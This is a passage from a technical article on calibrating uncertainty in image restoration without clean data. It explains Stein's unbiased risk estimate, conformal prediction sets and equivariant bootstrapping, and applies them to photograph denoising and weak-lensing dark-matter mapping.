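where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squares. If $A$ changes nothing, this is the ordinary mean squared error. For a blurred photograph, it is the difference between the true and the restored image after the same blur has been applied to both.

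### Estimating the error without the truth

The user can't compute $s$, but can compute the residual, which is the mean squared difference between the measurement $y$ and the prediction $h(y) = A\hat x(y)$. The residual alone is a poor guide, because a method that returns a noisy photograph unchanged has a residual of zero without removing any noise.

Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) corrects the residual. Since $y - h(y)$ equals $Ax - h(y)$ plus the noise, expanding the square gives

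$$\frac1m\|y-h(y)\|^2 = s(x,y) + \frac1m\|\varepsilon\|^2 + \frac2m\,\varepsilon\cdot Ax - \frac2m\,\varepsilon\cdot h(y).$$

Now average over the noise, with the true image fixed. The second term on the right becomes $\sigma^2$. The third becomes zero, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the image. Rearranging the rest gives

$$\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1m\|y-h(y)\|^2\Big] - \sigma^2 + \frac2m\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\cdot h(y)].$$

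The last term is large when the reconstruction follows the noise. It still contains the unknown $\varepsilon$, but the statistician Charles Stein showed that for Gaussian noise

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\cdot h(y)] = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial y_i}\Big].$$

The sum on the right is the divergence of $h$, written $\mathrm{div}\,h$. It adds up how much each output value changes when the corresponding measured value changes. If raising a measured pixel by 0.01 raises the restored pixel by 0.008, then 80% of the noise in that pixel passes into the restored pixel. The user can find the divergence by changing the measured values and rerunning the restoration method, without knowing the noise.

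The proof for a single pixel is one line of calculus. The Gaussian density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varepsilon\,\varphi(\varepsilon) = -\sigma^2\varphi'(\varepsilon)$, so integration by parts gives

$$\int \varepsilon\,g(\varepsilon)\,\varphi(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \sigma^2\int g'(\varepsilon)\,\varphi(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

for any reasonably smooth function $g$. Putting the pieces together gives the estimate

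$$\mathrm{SURE}(y) = \frac1m\|y-h(y)\|^2 - \sigma^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\,\mathrm{div}\,h(y).$$

Suppose that $A$ changes nothing, the noise variance is 0.01, and the true pixel values have a mean square of 0.25. A crude restoration method multiplies every measured value by 0.8. Its error is $0.8\varepsilon - 0.2x$, with an expected mean square of 0.64 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.0164. SURE reaches the same number without using $x$:

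| Term | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.04 × (0.25 + 0.01) | 0.0104 |
| Minus the noise variance | | −0.0100 |
| Plus the part for following the noise | 2 × 0.01 × 0.8 | +0.0160 |
| SURE | | 0.0164 |

For the unchanged photograph, the residual is zero and the divergence is $m$, so SURE is −0.01 + 0.02 = 0.01. Multiplying by 0.8 therefore made the photograph worse. The best factor is about 0.96, with an error of 0.0096. A user could find it by trying several factors and keeping the one with the lowest SURE.

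### Probing a neural network

The divergence is obvious for the factor of 0.8, but for a neural network it is a sum of $m$ unknown sensitivities. A small colour photograph of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 values, and measuring the sensitivities by changing one value at a time would mean running the network once for each value.

Ramani, Blu and Unser (2008), in *Monte-Carlo Sure*, introduced a random method that works for any denoiser, even if the user can't see inside it. It changes all the values at once by a small random pattern and checks how far the output moves in the direction of the pattern:

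$$\mathrm{div}\,h(y) \approx \frac{b\cdot\big(h(y+\tau b)-h(y)\big)}{\tau}.$$

The entries of the pattern $b$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\tau$ is a small number.

An example with two pixels shows why this works. Suppose each restored pixel changes by 0.5 times the change in its own measured value plus 0.2 times the change in the other's. The divergence is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The pattern (1, 1) gives 1.4, and the pattern (1, −1) gives 0.6. The pixels' influence on each other adds 0.4 to the first result and subtracts 0.4 from the second, so it cancels in the average, which is 1.

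Tachella and Davies (2026) explain in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* that one pattern is usually enough for an image, because denoisers mostly act locally and a single pattern in effect averages many nearly independent trials in different parts of the picture. They suggest a $\tau$ of around 1% of the noise's standard deviation. Everink and colleagues avoid choosing $\tau$ by using automatic differentiation, the technique neural-network software uses in training, to compute the effect of an infinitely small change.

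### From estimated errors to prediction sets

The rest of the method is split conformal prediction with estimated errors in place of true ones:

1. Restore each of $M$ noisy images and compute its SURE.
2. Sort the results and take the one at position $(M+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 900 images and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 811th smallest. Call it $Q$.
3. For a new measurement $y$, return the set of all images whose error relative to the restored one is at most $Q$:

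$$C(y) = \Big\{x : \frac1m\|Ax-A\hat x(y)\|^2 \le Q\Big\}.$$

The threshold $Q$ is the size parameter here, and the loss is 1 if the true image lies outside the set. The set contains too many images to list, but the threshold is useful as an upper limit on the error. The images that need restoring can also serve as calibration data, with the threshold for each image computed from the SURE values of the others. A hospital can then calibrate on this month's patients without any clean scans.

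A limit on the average squared error across an image does not restrict where the error falls. Suppose that $Q$ is 0.001 for a colour photograph of 128 × 128 pixels with values between 0 and 1. The set then contains images that differ from the restored one by about 0.03 everywhere. It also contains images that match it except in a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, where they differ by half the brightness range. A doctor who wants to know whether a small spot on a scan is real would learn little from such a set.

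### Denoising and deblurring

Everink and colleagues tested the method on DIV2K, a collection of high-quality photographs, to which they added noise by computer. In both experiments they calibrated on 900 noisy images and tested on 200 noisy images for which they also had the clean originals.

The first experiment was denoising 128 × 128 pixel colour crops of photographs, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The restoration method was DRUNet, a neural network trained to minimise the average SURE on the noisy images. Neither training nor calibration used clean images.

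The second experiment used photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, with a slanted blur much stronger along one axis than the other and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The restoration method was Polyblur, which needs no training and approximately reverses a known blur with a polynomial formula.

For comparison, they also calibrated each method in the usual way, with clean originals. They tried confidence levels from 0% to 100%, and in both experiments the share of test images inside their sets stayed close to the intended level. The results with and without clean originals were nearly the same. In the denoising experiment, the SURE values were slightly more spread out than the true errors.

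With 200 test images, the measured coverage at a 90% target has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so the experiments could not have detected a small bias, though they do rule out a large one under these conditions.

The denoising experiment has a weakness that the deblurring experiment avoids. Everink and colleagues calibrated DRUNet on the same 900 noisy images they had trained it on. SURE assumes that the restoration method stays fixed as the noise varies, but different noise in the training images would have produced a different network. SURE's divergence term omits this dependence, so SURE can underestimate the error on training images and make the sets too small. The good coverage suggests that the effect was minor here, but it might not be with fewer images or a larger network. A user can avoid the problem by keeping some noisy images out of training and calibrating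 on those.

### When the noise comes from counting photons

Gaussian noise is a poor model for images taken in very little light, where the sensor counts individual photons. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. *Self-supervised conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification in Poisson imaging problems* (Tamo Amougou, Pereyra and Pascal, 2025) extends the method to this case. In its model, the expected counts are $\gamma Ax$, where $\gamma$ is the number of photons per unit of brightness. With $\gamma = 4$, a pixel of brightness 0.5 receives two photons on average, and its measured brightness $y/\gamma$ has a standard deviation of 0.35.

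The estimate of the error has the same three parts as SURE:

$$\mathrm{PURE}(y) = \frac1m\Big\|\frac{y}{\gamma}-h(y)\Big\|^2 - \frac{1}{\gamma^2 m}\sum_{i=1}^m y_i + \frac{2}{\gamma m}\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial y_i}.$$

Since the noise now depends on the brightness, no single $\sigma^2$ fits every pixel, so the variance comes from the photon counts instead. A pixel with two photons contributes 2/16 = 0.125, which is the variance of its measured brightness if its true brightness is 0.5.

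The last term is an approximation. The exact formula for Poisson noise uses the change in the output when one photon is removed, and the derivative is a good substitute only if a single photon makes little difference. Tachella and Davies point out that the approximation treats the Poisson noise as roughly Gaussian. It should therefore be least reliable when counts are low.

Tamo Amougou and colleagues tested such a case by denoising colour photographs from DIV2K with $\gamma = 4$. They also deblurred greyscale photographs with $\gamma = 60$. Both experiments again used 900 noisy images for calibration and 200 pairs for testing. In both, coverage was close to the intended level, even with so few photons.

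The comparison with supervised calibration is less direct here than in the Gaussian experiments, because the supervised version also used a network trained on clean originals. The two versions' sets were therefore centred on different restored images. Similar coverage shows that both thresholds suited their networks, but it doesn't show whether the sets were equally small, because a worse network can reach the same coverage with a larger threshold. Both neural networks in the self-supervised versions were again calibrated on their own training images.

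### Why physics can stand in for labels

With noisy measurements, the user knows how a true image turns into a measurement. Tachella and Davies give a theorem for denoising that, when the noise is Gaussian and known, different distributions of clean images always lead to different distributions of noisy ones. The noisy images therefore contain information about the clean ones. Unlabelled photographs don't contain the same information about their labels because, as the wolf example showed, they can be identical in two worlds with different labels.

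SURE also requires no assumption about what the images show, because it is unbiased for each individual image, whether of a face or a galaxy. If the kind of image changes, the user can recalibrate on the new noisy images with almost no extra work. The description of the instrument must still be correct, but an engineer can often test that in a laboratory.

Everink and colleagues argue that the bias from using SURE is probably much smaller than the bias from a shift in the data between calibration and use. That is plausible if the description of the instrument is right. Their experiments don't test this claim, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the calibration photographs and the computer added exactly the noise and blur that the method assumed.

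### A small error in the noise level

The noise level has to be very accurate. Suppose that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, that a good denoiser lowers the mean squared error from 0.01 to 0.001, and that a tenth of the noise gets through, so that the divergence is $0.1m$. If the user enters a wrong noise level, the expected SURE changes as follows:

| Assumed standard deviation | Estimated error |
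|---|---|
| 0.095 | 0.0018 |
| 0.100 (correct) | 0.0010 |
| 0.101 | 0.0008 |
| 0.105 | 0.0002 |
| 0.110 | −0.0007 |

If the assumed noise level is 5% too high, SURE underestimates the error by four fifths, and if it is 10% too high, SURE gives an impossible negative estimate. This gets worse as the denoiser improves, because SURE then calculates a small error as the difference between two large numbers. Tachella and Davies report that networks trained with SURE on images of handwritten digits also became significantly worse when the assumed noise level was off by more than 10%.

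Two photographs of the same still scene would solve this problem. The user restores the first and compares the result with the unrestored second. Their mean squared difference is, on average, the restoration's mean squared error plus the noise variance, because the noise in the second photograph is independent of the first. Half the mean squared difference between the two unrestored photographs estimates the noise variance, which the user can then subtract. The noise must be independent between the photographs, with a mean of zero and the same variance in both, but it need not be Gaussian and its level need not be known. The drawback is that the restoration uses only one photograph, and so only half of the available light.

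Noise can also be correlated between neighbouring pixels. Tachella and Davies say this can result from how an instrument avoids artefacts when it samples an image. A more general version of SURE allows for correlated noise, but the user also needs to know the correlations.

### What the instrument must not erase

Everink and colleagues require $A$ to have full rank, meaning that no two images give the same noise-free measurement. If a sensor has a dead pixel, the measurement contains no information about that part of the scene. An error there adds nothing to $s$, however large it is, so the set includes images with any value for that pixel.

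A blur can come close to this without breaking the rule. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of two pixels, like the one in the photon-counting experiment, leaves only 0.7% of the contrast of stripes that repeat every four pixels. The error formula squares this factor, so a mistake in such stripes counts about 20,000 times less than it would in the sharp image. The prediction set can have the right coverage and still include images with and without the stripes. Good coverage therefore doesn't mean that the fine detail restored from a blurred photograph is reliable.

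An error in $A$ is also hard to detect. Suppose the camera keeps 25% of the contrast of some pattern, but the engineer believes it keeps 50%. A pattern with a true contrast of 0.4 then has a contrast of 0.1 in the measurement and 0.2 in the restoration. Under the engineer's model, a contrast of 0.2 would produce exactly the measured 0.1, so SURE estimates almost no error, even though the restored pattern has only half the true contrast.

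### Many pixels and similar images

SURE is correct on average, but calibration uses a quantile of the estimates, the 811th smallest value. Tachella and Davies report that the average SURE over 256 noisy images of handwritten digits tracked the true test error well enough to show when to stop training. Random errors in the individual estimates largely cancel in such an average, but they also spread the estimates out and so move the quantile.

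For a denoiser that removes nearly all the noise, the error of SURE on one image has a standard deviation of about $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/m}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, this is 0.0005 for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels and 0.00006 for a colour photograph of 128 × 128 pixels. If the true error is around 0.001, the estimate is typically off by 6% for the photograph and 50% for the digit.

The effect on coverage depends on how large the spread of this random error is relative to the spread of the true errors across images. If both errors are normally distributed and independent, and the random error has half the spread of the true errors, sets designed for 90% coverage achieve about 92%. If the spreads are equal, they achieve about 96%. For targets below 50%, coverage falls below the target instead. The effect is negligible for large photographs, which fits the results on DIV2K.

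The images must also be exchangeable, so a threshold calibrated on a mix of day and night photographs may be too small for night photographs alone. Even with the right mix, every image gets the same threshold. Restoration is usually harder for grass or hair than for a clear sky, so the 10% of images that fall outside their sets will mostly be detailed ones.

The method could do better here, because SURE also estimates the new image's own error. If a photograph of a clear sky has a SURE of 0.0003 with a random error of 0.00006, its true error is very probably below 0.0005, even if the common threshold is 0.002. Tachella and Davies mention this use of SURE and an extension that estimates its uncertainty. For large images with well-understood noise, a limit based on the image's own SURE would be more informative than a quantile across many images, but it would depend even more directly on having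 the correct noise level.

Replacing the true errors with SURE makes the usual conformal guarantee approximate, and Everink and colleagues give no finite-sample guarantee for their sets. Tamo Amougou and colleagues leave a mathematical guarantee to future work. Such a guarantee would have to account for the number of images, pixels and random probes, and for the smoothness of the restoration method. Neither method has a failure probability $\delta$, though Aldridge, Liaudat and colleagues have since combined SURE with RCPS in *Self-Supervised Conformal Prediction with Equivariant Bootstrapping for Image Uncertainty Quantification* (2026).

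## Mapping dark matter: simulated truth or self-supervised calibration

Nobody can observe the true map of dark matter, whereas a photographer could have taken a clean version of a noisy photograph by using a longer exposure. According to the standard model of cosmology, dark matter makes up about 85% of all matter, but astronomers can detect it only through its gravity. That gravity bends the light of more distant galaxies and slightly stretches their images, an effect known as weak lensing. In mass mapping, astronomers use this stretching, or shear, to estimate the convergence, which is roughly proportional to the total mass along each line of sight.

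Galaxies have random shapes even before lensing, so averaging over the few in each pixel gives a noisy estimate of the shear. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for inverse problems* (Leterme, Fadili and Starck, 2024) uses 32 galaxies per square arcminute, or fewer than three per pixel, which gives the noise in a pixel a standard deviation of about 0.17. By comparison, the convergence in the paper's simulated maps differs from zero by more than 0.048 in only 2.8% of pixels.

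The measurement model is again $y = Ax + \varepsilon$, with $x$ the convergence map and $y$ the shear. The operator $A$ loses only the map's average, because a uniform sheet of mass produces no shear. The simplest reconstruction method, Kaiser–Squires, undoes $A$ and smooths the result to suppress the noise.

### Calibrating on simulated universes

Since there are no true maps, Leterme and colleagues calibrated on simulated ones. They took convergence maps from the κTNG cosmological simulations, computed the shear, and added noise matching that of a real survey, the Hubble telescope's observations of the COSMOS field. They used 100 maps for calibration and 125 for testing. Every pixel got an interval for its convergence, and the intervals were meant to miss the true value in at most 4.6% of pixels.

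They compared RCPS with conformalised quantile regression (CQR), a form of conformal prediction that corrects existing intervals. At each pixel, CQR records how far the true value lies outside the initial interval in each of the 100 maps; the number is negative if the value lies inside. It then widens the interval by the 97th smallest of these numbers. CQR therefore corrects each pixel separately, whereas RCPS uses a single $\lambda$ for the whole map. The RCPS loss is the share of pixels whose true value lies outside the interval.

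The table shows the results for MCALens, a reconstruction method that treats the map as a smooth random field plus a few sharp peaks.

| Calibration | Pixels missed | Mean length of interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 0.027 |
| CQR | 4.5% | 0.071 |
| RCPS, $\delta = 0.5$ | 3.1% | 0.079 |
| RCPS, $\delta = 0.2$ | 2.1% | 0.094 |
| RCPS, $\delta = 0.05$ | 1.0% | 0.123 |

Leterme and colleagues conclude that RCPS tends to be too conservative with small calibration sets and that CQR is the better choice when data are limited. They acknowledge that RCPS gives more control, because CQR guarantees its miss rate only on average over calibration sets.

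The paper's description of the RCPS bound can't be quite right. It gives Hoeffding's formula, whose margin with 100 maps is 0.12 at $\delta = 0.05$ and 0.059 at $\delta = 0.5$. Either margin alone exceeds the target of 0.046, so no intervals would have qualified. The results in the table must have come from a tighter bound.

No bound could have done much better at $\delta = 0.05$, though. The miss rate varied by only about half a percentage point from map to map, but a valid bound has to allow for rare maps on which the intervals miss every pixel. Even if all 100 losses were equal, Gaffke's bound would require them to be below 1.6%. With 1,000 independent maps the limit would be about 4.3%, and the RCPS intervals would be little wider than those from CQR. RCPS does worse in this comparison mostly because the calibration set is small.

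Leterme, Tersenov and colleagues (2026), in *A plug-and-play approach with fast uncertainty quantification for weak-lensing mass mapping*, used 1,024 calibration maps but kept CQR because they wanted the tightest possible error bars. It isn't clear that RCPS could have used all these maps, because they were made by randomly rotating and cropping 57 nearly independent simulated fields. With about 18 crops per field, many overlap, so a bound computed as if all 1,024 were independent would be too optimistic.

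The 2026 paper introduces PnPMass, which alternates between fitting the measured shear and removing noise with a neural network. The same network works for surveys with different noise levels, so a new survey requires only a new calibration. Calibration took less than two minutes, compared with more than 30 hours for training. After calibration, every method's intervals missed about the same share of pixels, and PnPMass had the shortest intervals. DeepMass, a network trained for this survey's exact noise and gaps, produced slightly more accurate maps but longer intervals.

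### Missing the peaks

Cosmologists care most about the dense peaks in a map, but controlling the average miss rate over all pixels does little to ensure that the intervals cover them. The pixels above 0.048 make up 2.8% of the total, so intervals that missed every one of them could still meet the 4.6% target. In the 2024 experiments, the miss rate in dense regions stayed far above the target after calibration. With Wiener filtering, the typical error there was 0.072, twice the average half-length of the calibrated intervals. MCALens, which was designed to recover peaks, did better on them but still missed too many of their pixels.

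Neither RCPS nor CQR guarantees anything about peaks specifically. A separate guarantee for peaks would need its own loss, such as the share of dense pixels missed. This loss can be computed on the simulations, where the truly dense pixels are known.

### When the simulated universe is the wrong one

A simulation needs values for the cosmological parameters, such as the amount of matter and how strongly it clumps. κTNG uses a single set of values. Astronomers want mass maps partly to estimate these same parameters, so to calibrate with a simulation they must first assume values for them.

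If the real universe is clumpier than the simulated one, real maps have more and higher peaks, and the reconstruction errors are probably larger. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the intervals extend two standard deviations either way. If real errors are 10% larger than simulated ones, the share of missed pixels rises from 4.6% to 6.9%, and the rise does not appear in the calibration data.

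Reweighting the simulated shear maps to resemble the observed ones isn't a sound correction, because it assumes that the distribution of true mass maps given the shear stays the same (covariate shift). That distribution changes between simulation and observation, because the distribution of mass maps changes while the physics that turns a mass map into shear does not. This is label shift, which can be corrected for classifiers using a confusion matrix, but here the label is an entire map, and a confusion matrix can't be tabulated for maps.

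In 2024, Leterme and colleagues postulated that a different cosmology would change the results only marginally, but said this needed further investigation. The 2026 paper suggests training the network on a range of plausible cosmologies, but also leaves open how robust the method is. Including a mixture of cosmologies in the calibration set would help, but it would control the risk only on average over the mixture. The real universe has one set of parameters, and the risk for that set could be higher than the average, as in the hidden coin problem.

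### Regions from a bootstrap

Aldridge and colleagues apply Kaiser–Squires reconstruction to each observed shear map and build a region of plausible maps around the result, without using any simulated truth.

The usual way to do this is the parametric bootstrap. It treats the reconstruction as if it were the truth, computes its shear, adds fresh noise and reconstructs again. The differences between the new reconstructions and the original are used to estimate the original's error.

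The bootstrap badly underestimates the error when the reconstruction has lost detail. Suppose smoothing keeps 10% of the contrast of a fine pattern. The reconstruction's error is then 90% of the true contrast. The bootstrap starts from the reconstructed pattern, which has only 10% of the true contrast, and smoothing removes 90% of that, so the estimated error is 9% of the true contrast. In squared error, the estimate is about a hundred times too small.

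Tachella and Pereyra (2023), in *Equivariant Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Inverse Problems*, reduce this bias with symmetries. Rotating a plausible map gives another plausible map. Their equivariant bootstrap therefore applies a random transformation before it computes the new measurement, and undoes the transformation after reconstructing:

$$\tilde y = A\,T\hat x + \tilde\varepsilon, \qquad \tilde x = T^{-1}\hat x(\tilde y).$$

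Here $T$ is the transformation and $\tilde\varepsilon$ is the fresh noise. For an image with missing pixels, a shift moves a known part of the picture into the gap, which tests how well the method fills it. Tachella and Pereyra show that this works if the instrument or the reconstruction method treats the transformed image differently from the original; otherwise the transformation adds no new information.

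Aldridge and colleagues combine flips, rotations by 90 degrees and shifts of up to two pixels with filters that weaken the finest or the coarsest patterns to 5% of their strength. The filters and the use of RCPS follow *Uncertainty quantification for fast reconstruction methods using augmented equivariant bootstrap* (2024), a radio astronomy paper whose method needed true images for calibration.

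They argue that flips and rotations help because the lensing operator depends on direction. However, Kaiser–Squires reverses the operator exactly in their experiment, where the noise is constant and no pixels are missing. This leaves only a circular smoothing, which affects flipped, rotated and shifted maps in the same way. The filters don't expose lost detail either, because filtering and smoothing give the same result in either order. Undoing a filter multiplies the weakened patterns by 20, including the fresh noise in them. The extra spread in the bootstrap is therefore amplified noise, and its size depends on how the filters were tuned. Everink and colleagues had already warned that equivariant bootstrapping struggles with mild problems such as denoising, for which a useful symmetry is hard to find.

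### From bootstrap regions to calibrated ones

A region of the wrong size is still useful if calibration can correct it. The rest of the procedure works as follows:

1. For each reconstruction $\hat x(y)$, generate 100 bootstrap maps and compute their mean squared distance from it, measured in the shear.
2. Take the quantile of these distances at the desired confidence level. Call it $q(y)$. It differs from map to map.
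3. Estimate the true error of each reconstruction from its noisy shear with SURE.
4. Scale every region by the same factor $\lambda$, so that it contains all maps $x$ with

$$\frac1m\|Ax - A\hat x(y)\|^2 < \lambda\,q(y).$$

5. Count a calibration map as missed if its SURE value is at least $\lambda\,q(y)$, and choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which the exact binomial bound on the miss rate is at most $\alpha$.

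For example, if $q(y)$ is 0.0002 and SURE is 0.0003, the map counts as covered once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.5. With 1,000 calibration maps and $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, the procedure may leave up to 87 maps outside their regions.

The noise may differ between pixels, so SURE needs the noise covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in place of a single variance. The correct formula is

$$\mathrm{SURE}(y) = \frac1m\|y-A\hat x(y)\|^2 - \frac1m\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \frac2m\mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma\,\frac{\partial A\hat x(y)}{\partial y}\Big),$$

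where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Aldridge and colleagues omit the factor $1/m$ before $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ in their main formula. This is presumably a misprint, because the corresponding formula in their appendix includes it. The difference is huge. Each pixel of the shear map has two components, so a map of 300 × 300 pixels gives 180,000 measurements. With a noise variance of 0.03, the printed formula would subtract 5,400 instead of 0.03. Every estimate would be negative, and every map would count as covered.

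### The test

Aldridge and colleagues tested the method on κTNG maps of 300 × 300 pixels. They calibrated on 1,000 noisy shear maps and tested on another 1,000, with $\delta = 0.1$ and confidence levels in steps of one percentage point. The calibrated regions had coverage close to the target at every confidence level. Without calibration, the equivariant bootstrap did better than the parametric bootstrap, whose regions contained almost none of the test maps.

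That near-total failure makes sense because the parametric bootstrap reproduces the noise but little of the error from lost detail. In experiments by Leterme and colleagues with nearly the same smoothing, noise accounted for only about 40% of Kaiser–Squires's mean squared error, and lost detail for most of the rest. The error is averaged over 90,000 pixels and hardly varies, so a region based on half the true error excludes nearly every true map.

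Aldridge and colleagues expect their regions to be more compact than those of Everink and colleagues, who use one threshold for all images. But Aldridge and colleagues report only coverage, not the size of either kind of region.

### Counting misses with noisy scores

The RCPS theorem requires the true loss of each calibration example, which here depends on whether the true map lies in its region. SURE instead gives a noisy estimate of the error. Although this estimate is unbiased, the number of estimates above a threshold can still be a biased estimate of the number of true errors above it.

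Suppose that 84% of maps are easy, with a true error of 1, and 16% are hard, with a true error of 2. The estimated error is exact for easy maps and either 1 or 3, with equal probability, for hard ones, so it is correct on average for every map. All regions have the same size before scaling. A threshold just above 1 excludes all the hard maps, so the true miss rate is 16%. But only half of the hard maps have an estimate above the threshold, so the procedure counts about 80 misses among 1,000 maps. The binomial bound is then about 0.092, which is below $\alpha = 0.1$, so the procedure accepts the threshold.

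More calibration maps would not help. With 100,000 of them, the bound would fall to about 0.081, while the true miss rate would stay at 16%. The binomial bound allows for the chance that the calibration sample is unrepresentative, but not for errors in the losses themselves. The procedure guarantees only that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a share $\alpha$ of future SURE values will exceed their thresholds.

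The bias can also make regions designed for high coverage too large, because symmetric random errors of similar size on every map spread out the estimates.

### How noisy SURE is on these maps

The noise in SURE hardly mattered for photographs, because some are much harder to restore than others and their true errors vary widely. It matters far more for simulated mass maps of the same size, because they are statistically alike and their true errors vary little.

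We can make a rough estimate from the results of Leterme and colleagues, whose Kaiser–Squires maps had an error of 0.0211 per pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.0008 between maps. Squaring this and averaging over two shear components per pixel gives the first two rows below. The third row is the noise variance times $\sqrt{2/m}$, the approximation for a method that removes nearly all the noise.

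| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Average true error | 0.00022 |
| Spread of true errors between maps | 0.000017 |
| Random error of SURE on one map | 0.0001 |

On these figures, SURE's random error is about six times the spread it is supposed to measure. If both are normally distributed and the bootstrap quantiles are nearly equal, regions designed for 90% coverage would contain practically all true maps, and regions designed for 40% would contain about 6% of them. Aldridge and colleagues may have used less noise. Even with half the noise standard deviation, regions designed for 90% coverage would contain about 99% of true maps.

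This is hard to reconcile with coverage close to the target at every level, unless the bootstrap quantiles vary widely between maps. Another possible explanation is that the test regions were checked against SURE values rather than the simulated true maps. Aldridge and colleagues don't say which they used. If they used SURE, the result shows only that calibration and test estimates have the same distribution, which was true by design. The simulations contain the true maps, so comparing each SURE value with the true error would settle the question.

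One can restore a guarantee by enlarging the regions. Suppose that SURE underestimates the true error by more than $t$ with probability at most $\eta$. A true error above $\lambda q(y) + t$ then requires either a SURE value above $\lambda q(y)$ or an unusually large underestimate, so

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s > \lambda q(y)+t\big) \le \mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{SURE}(y) > \lambda q(y)\big) + \eta,$$

where $s$ is the true error. Calibrating at the level $\alpha-\eta$ and adding $t$ to every threshold gives a valid RCPS. With $\eta = 0.01$ and the random error in the table, $t$ would be about 0.00023, as large as the average true error itself. The regions would be safe but much larger than necessary.

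### From simulated maps to a real survey

SURE is even more sensitive to a wrong noise level here than it was for photographs. If the assumed standard deviation is 1% too high, the assumed noise variance is about 0.0006 too high. That is nearly three times the average true error, so most estimates would be negative and the regions far too small. Even a 0.1% error would change the estimate by about a quarter. Leterme and colleagues estimated the noise from the observed shapes of galaxies and treated the shear's contribution to these shapes as negligible. This approximation is reasonable for most purposes but may not be accurate enough for SURE. Aldridge and colleagues knew the noise level exactly in their experiment.

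They also replaced the survey's uneven noise with constant noise and left out its mask, which covers pixels that have no data because of bright stars or the edge of the survey. The formula for SURE can handle uneven noise, but the mask is a more serious problem because SURE can't detect errors in parts of the map that the remaining shear doesn't constrain. Without a mask, the only such part is the map's average.

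The guarantee also requires many observations from the same distribution, but there is only one sky, and the COSMOS field provides a single map of the size used in the experiment. A thousand such maps would cover about 2,100 square degrees, an area that only large surveys, such as that of the Euclid space telescope, observe. Cutting a survey into patches loses the structures that extend across several patches, and neighbouring patches aren't independent because they share structures. Aldridge and colleagues mention generating artificial shear maps from one observation instead, but warn that these may not be exchangeable with independent maps of the universe.

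As with photographs, a limit on the average error only loosely constrains the error at any one place in the map. A region that allows an average squared error of 0.00045 per pixel includes maps in which the convergence of a patch of 10 × 10 pixels is higher by 0.5, ten times the level that counts as dense. The intervals calibrated on simulations do give a separate range for each pixel, although they are least reliable at the peaks.
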